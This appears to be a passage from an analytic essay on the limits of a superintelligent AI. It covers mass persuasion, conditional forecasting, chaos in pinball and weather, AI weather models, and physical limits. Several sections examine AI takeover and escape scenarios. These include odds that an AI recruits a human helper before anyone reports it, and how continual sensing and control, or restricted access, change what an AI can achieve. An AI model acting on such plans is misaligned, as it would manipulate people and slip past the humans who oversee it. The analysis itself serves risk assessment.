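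If one person in twenty had such a conversation and responded as these participants did, the shift in average opinion across the population would be about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. That might decide a very close vote held the next day, but it wouldn't transform a country. The participants had also volunteered and were paid for their time. Most people who get a political message from a stranger won't discuss it for 14 minutes.

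But an AI could reach far more people than any human campaign. A million conversations of that length would take one person about 130 years of full-time work, and an AI can hold them all at once. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a chatbot with its own aims wouldn't need to find an audience, and it could return to the same subject many times. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people get used to them. An opponent could also use an equally persuasive AI to argue the other side, as Barak and Edelman would expect.

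Some plans can succeed without changing public opinion. In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, the AI has to persuade only one person to mix some chemicals. It can ask many people, so its average effect on opinion matters little, but each request risks someone raising the alarm. If one person in a hundred agrees and one in a hundred of the others reports the request, the AI has about an even chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it. If one in ten of the others reports it, the chance is about 9%. Better persuasion and knowing whom to ask both improve these odds.

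A plan that does have to steer a society needs forecasts of what will happen if the planner takes a certain action, not just forecasts of what is likely to happen, like those in the tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected AI to have improved since, but still thought the best superforecasters were ahead.

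The cup's questions also cover only four months, but a plan to gain power over a country could take years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods that long. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

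## Pinball and weather: where better search does not help

Political forecasts get less accurate further into the future, but nobody can say exactly when they must fail. For some physical systems, people can calculate that limit. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to completely different results. If an error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times larger after 10 days and a million times larger after 20. This can happen even in a system whose laws involve no element of chance. A forecaster who knows the laws perfectly will still go wrong eventually unless they also know the starting state perfectly.

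### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out an example that needs only simple geometry. Three disks stand near the top of a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm. A ball bounces between the disks without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

To see how an error grows, imagine two balls travelling towards the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

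1. Because the disk is curved, the balls meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d* ÷ *R*, where *R* is the disk's radius.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the difference. The two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2*d* ÷ *R*.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*dL* ÷ *R* apart.

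With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the distance by at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5, so

error after *N* bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error

Two balls start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Each bounce multiplies the gap by 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, which makes it 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

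Better measurement helps little, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision. A millionfold improvement adds only eight or nine bounces (log(10⁶) ÷ log(5) ≈ 8.6). Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it at about the fourth bounce, and someone who knows it to the width of an atom does so at about the twelfth. A faster computer doesn't help, because the geometry is already easy to compute.

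Heninger argues that quantum mechanics limits how small the starting error can be. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely a ball's position is defined, the less precisely its speed and direction are defined. He puts the minimum error at about the width of an atom and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

That is too strict, because the principle matters less for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between position and direction leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which allows at most about 22 bounces. In practice the limit would come sooner, since heat keeps the atoms in the ball and the disks moving. But the correction also illustrates his main point, since an error ten million times smaller allows only ten more bounces. A full quantum calculation wouldn't get around the limit, because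 it would give the odds of finding the ball in each place, and after enough bounces those odds spread over the whole board.

### Why weather forecasts run out

People usually say nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave the two-week limit.

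In 1969, Edward Lorenz, another meteorologist, gave a deeper reason for such a limit. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes simulations in which tiny disturbances grow quickly where warm air rises and water vapour condenses. The disturbances then spread to larger and larger weather patterns, affecting even the largest on the planet after about two weeks.

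Weather may have a harder limit than pinball. In pinball, an error grows by the same factor at each bounce, however small it is, so a better measurement always lets you predict further ahead. In the atmosphere, smaller errors seem to grow faster. Suppose, for illustration, that one improvement in measurement adds eight days to a useful forecast, the next adds four, the next two, and so on. The total gain would never reach 16 days, however many improvements followed. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

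Later studies have mostly given longer estimates. The figures in the table come from Vonich and Hakim's summary and don't all measure the same thing. An average of many forecasts, for example, loses much of the detail of a single one.

| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Error growth in an early model (1966) | About 14 days |
| Forecasts for the mid-latitudes with a tenth of today's starting error (2019) | About 15 days |
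| Detailed simulations started from nearly identical states, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| The same kind of simulation, tropics | Over 20 days |
| Averages of many forecasts (2015) | About 23 days |

AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather, have improved forecasts within this limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. An earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data would require 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed a forecaster who looks for a past day that closely resembles today. Like Levinthal's count of protein shapes, the estimate correctly ruled out one method but gave little evidence about others, such as a neural network that learns how one state of the atmosphere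 leads to the next.

But a typical model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained was still skilful for only 9.1 days. They also found that such models are accurate partly because their training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of those processes without the errors they cause. One system, Pangu-Weather, comes in versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing rapidly, and stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

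AI models are poor evidence of where the real limit on weather prediction lies. Selz and Craig found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way, and that some showed no sign of any fundamental limit. If a model lacks the process thought to cause the limit, its free-running simulations can't show on their own whether the atmosphere has one.

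### Whether the limit lies further out

Vonich and Hakim avoided part of this problem by comparing an AI model with real weather. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a past date. They compared the forecast with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast.

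Across 732 starting times in 2020, adjusting the starting conditions reduced the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86%. For a smaller set of 61 starting times, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, about twice the usual limit. The average adjustment was no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that large patterns in the atmosphere may depend only weakly on small ones.

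However, they found the better starting states by using the weather that followed, which nobody can do when forecasting next month. Some adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting the estimate of the starting weather. The adjusted starting states reduced the four-day error by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each past sequence of weather. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the start. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. If adjusting the model can produce such a good fit even when the model isn't the source of the error, a good fit from adjusting the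 starting state is weak evidence that the starting state was the problem. They write that the result "raises uncertainty" about reading their earlier work as evidence of a longer natural limit.

Some of the correction seems to be real. When the researchers accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts rose from 14% to 21%. It is therefore still unclear whether the limit for predicting large weather patterns is nearer two weeks or a month. The evidence doesn't show that anyone could make month-long forecasts in advance.

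It is easier to show that some failures come from present methods. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models forward for a year. Some forecasts blew up, drifted, or lost track of the seasons. The real atmosphere does none of these things, so these failures come from the models. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) reports that feeding a model its own output, step after step, gives a worse forecast than having it predict the same moment directly. That extra error is also avoidable. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model, trained on over 10,000 years of simulated climate, that makes long-range forecasts in one step. Its skill is comparable to that of the long-range system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

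Forecasters can also predict further ahead by leaving out detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It did about as well as the European centre's physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere. A farmer may benefit from knowing that next month will probably be dry, even if nobody can say whether it will rain on the 20th.

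### Superintelligence without omniscience

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue more generally that chaos would make even an agent with unlimited computing power poor at some tasks. They start from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object would find nothing uncertain, past or future. They reply that even if this is true of exact knowledge, no real agent can measure anything perfectly, and approximate knowledge of a chaotic system doesn't give even an approximate forecast for long.

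Intelligence may still help with chaotic systems. People can often predict a chaotic system's statistics, such as average rainfall in April, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that published both essays, applies this to stories about an AI escaping from confinement. In one story, the AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of factories. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. This seems right for any plan that needs one exact sequence of events and that the agent can't adjust after starting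 it.

AI Impacts also argues that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically becoming unpredictable in less than a second. If the whole brain is chaotic in ways that affect behaviour, an AI couldn't simulate a particular person, try a thousand messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. That is very uncertain, since brains also behave predictably in many ways. Persuasion doesn't require such a simulation anyway. The AI that beat champion debaters made many relevant claims, and needed only general information about what tends to persuade people.

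### Plans that don't need the forecast

Critics of the two essays mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it limits an agent's power much. They point out that people live in the same chaotic world and still farm, sail and build cities. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if people had already used nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Chaos theory can't show that they have, and the success of AI weather models shows that forecasters had left some of the structure in their own records unused.

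One reply is that an agent can choose a plan with no unpredictable steps. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players do this. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the board. Similarly, someone who builds a roof can stay dry without predicting when it will rain. A plan like this needs no special sensors or fast reactions, and it may work the first time. But the agent needs the materials, and for some goals there may be no plan that avoids unpredictable steps.

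Opponents can also make a situation unpredictable again. Heninger guesses that this is why some pinball machines release extra balls after a player has used the same ramp a few times. If a guard rolls dice to decide when to inspect a building, even a superintelligence can work out only the odds of an inspection at any given time.

Another reply is that an agent can correct its course as it goes. Suppose a device could measure the ball in Heninger's game and nudge it to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. If the device acts after every bounce, the error grows to only about half a millimetre between corrections, and the ball can stay between the disks indefinitely without anyone predicting the twelfth bounce or measuring anything as small as an atom. If the device acts only after every fourth bounce, the error exceeds 6 cm and the ball is lost.

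The device has to be fast and in the right place. At one metre per second, the ball crosses a gap in a twentieth of a second, so the device must measure, calculate and push about 20 times a second. A pinball player has only the flippers at the bottom of the board, while the neural network that controlled plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor could continually adjust magnetic coils around the plasma. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their efforts every day. Someone steering a company or a country may wait months to learn whether a correction worked, and each correction gives opponents another chance to notice.

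Critics also say that instability can help an agent, because a system that amplifies errors also amplifies deliberate pushes. In the pinball example, moving the ball sideways by two billionths of a metre changes its position by about 2 cm ten bounces later, so the agent needs much less force than it would in a stable system. But to choose where the ball ends up, the agent must already know its path to within two billionths of a metre. Otherwise the push changes the result without making the agent's preferred result any more likely.

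Steering the weather this way would be much harder. An agent would have to calculate the right push in a model and then apply it to the real atmosphere. The adjustments that Vonich and Hakim fitted to GraphCast lost about two-thirds of their benefit in a different model, and they involved changes in temperature, humidity and wind all over the globe. The agent also couldn't practise, because no day's weather happens twice. Small pushes are far more useful to an agent that can watch the result and push again, because it doesn't have to get the first one exactly right.

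Chaos hinders an agent much less if it can continually sense and act than if it has to plan everything in advance. Restricting an AI's access to sensors, machines and networks makes it rely more on planning in advance, but it doesn't rule out plans that work whatever happens.

### What physical laws rule out

Some limits apply even to an agent with excellent sensors and constant access. Conservation of energy means that no machine can give out more energy than it takes in and stores, so every physical plan needs a source of energy. The laws of thermodynamics also limit how efficiently a machine can use that energy. To keep a room at 20°C when it is 35°C outside, an air conditioner must use at least 5% as much energy as the heat it removes. An ordinary one uses perhaps 30%. A superintelligence might design one several times as efficient, but no design could be ten times as efficient.

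Even at the speed of light, a signal that follows the Earth's surface takes at least 0.13 seconds to reach the other side of the planet and return, and the pinball would hit two or three disks in that time. Corrections from a computer there would arrive too late, however intelligent it was. An agent that needs fast control must put some of its computing near the thing it controls, where people may be able to find it or switch it off.

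Some facts can be learned only by experiment. A superintelligence could choose a better experiment and learn more from the result, but it can't always get the result sooner. To learn how a new material holds up after ten years at the bottom of the sea, it must either wait ten years or find a faster test, and it would need evidence that the faster test gives the same answer.
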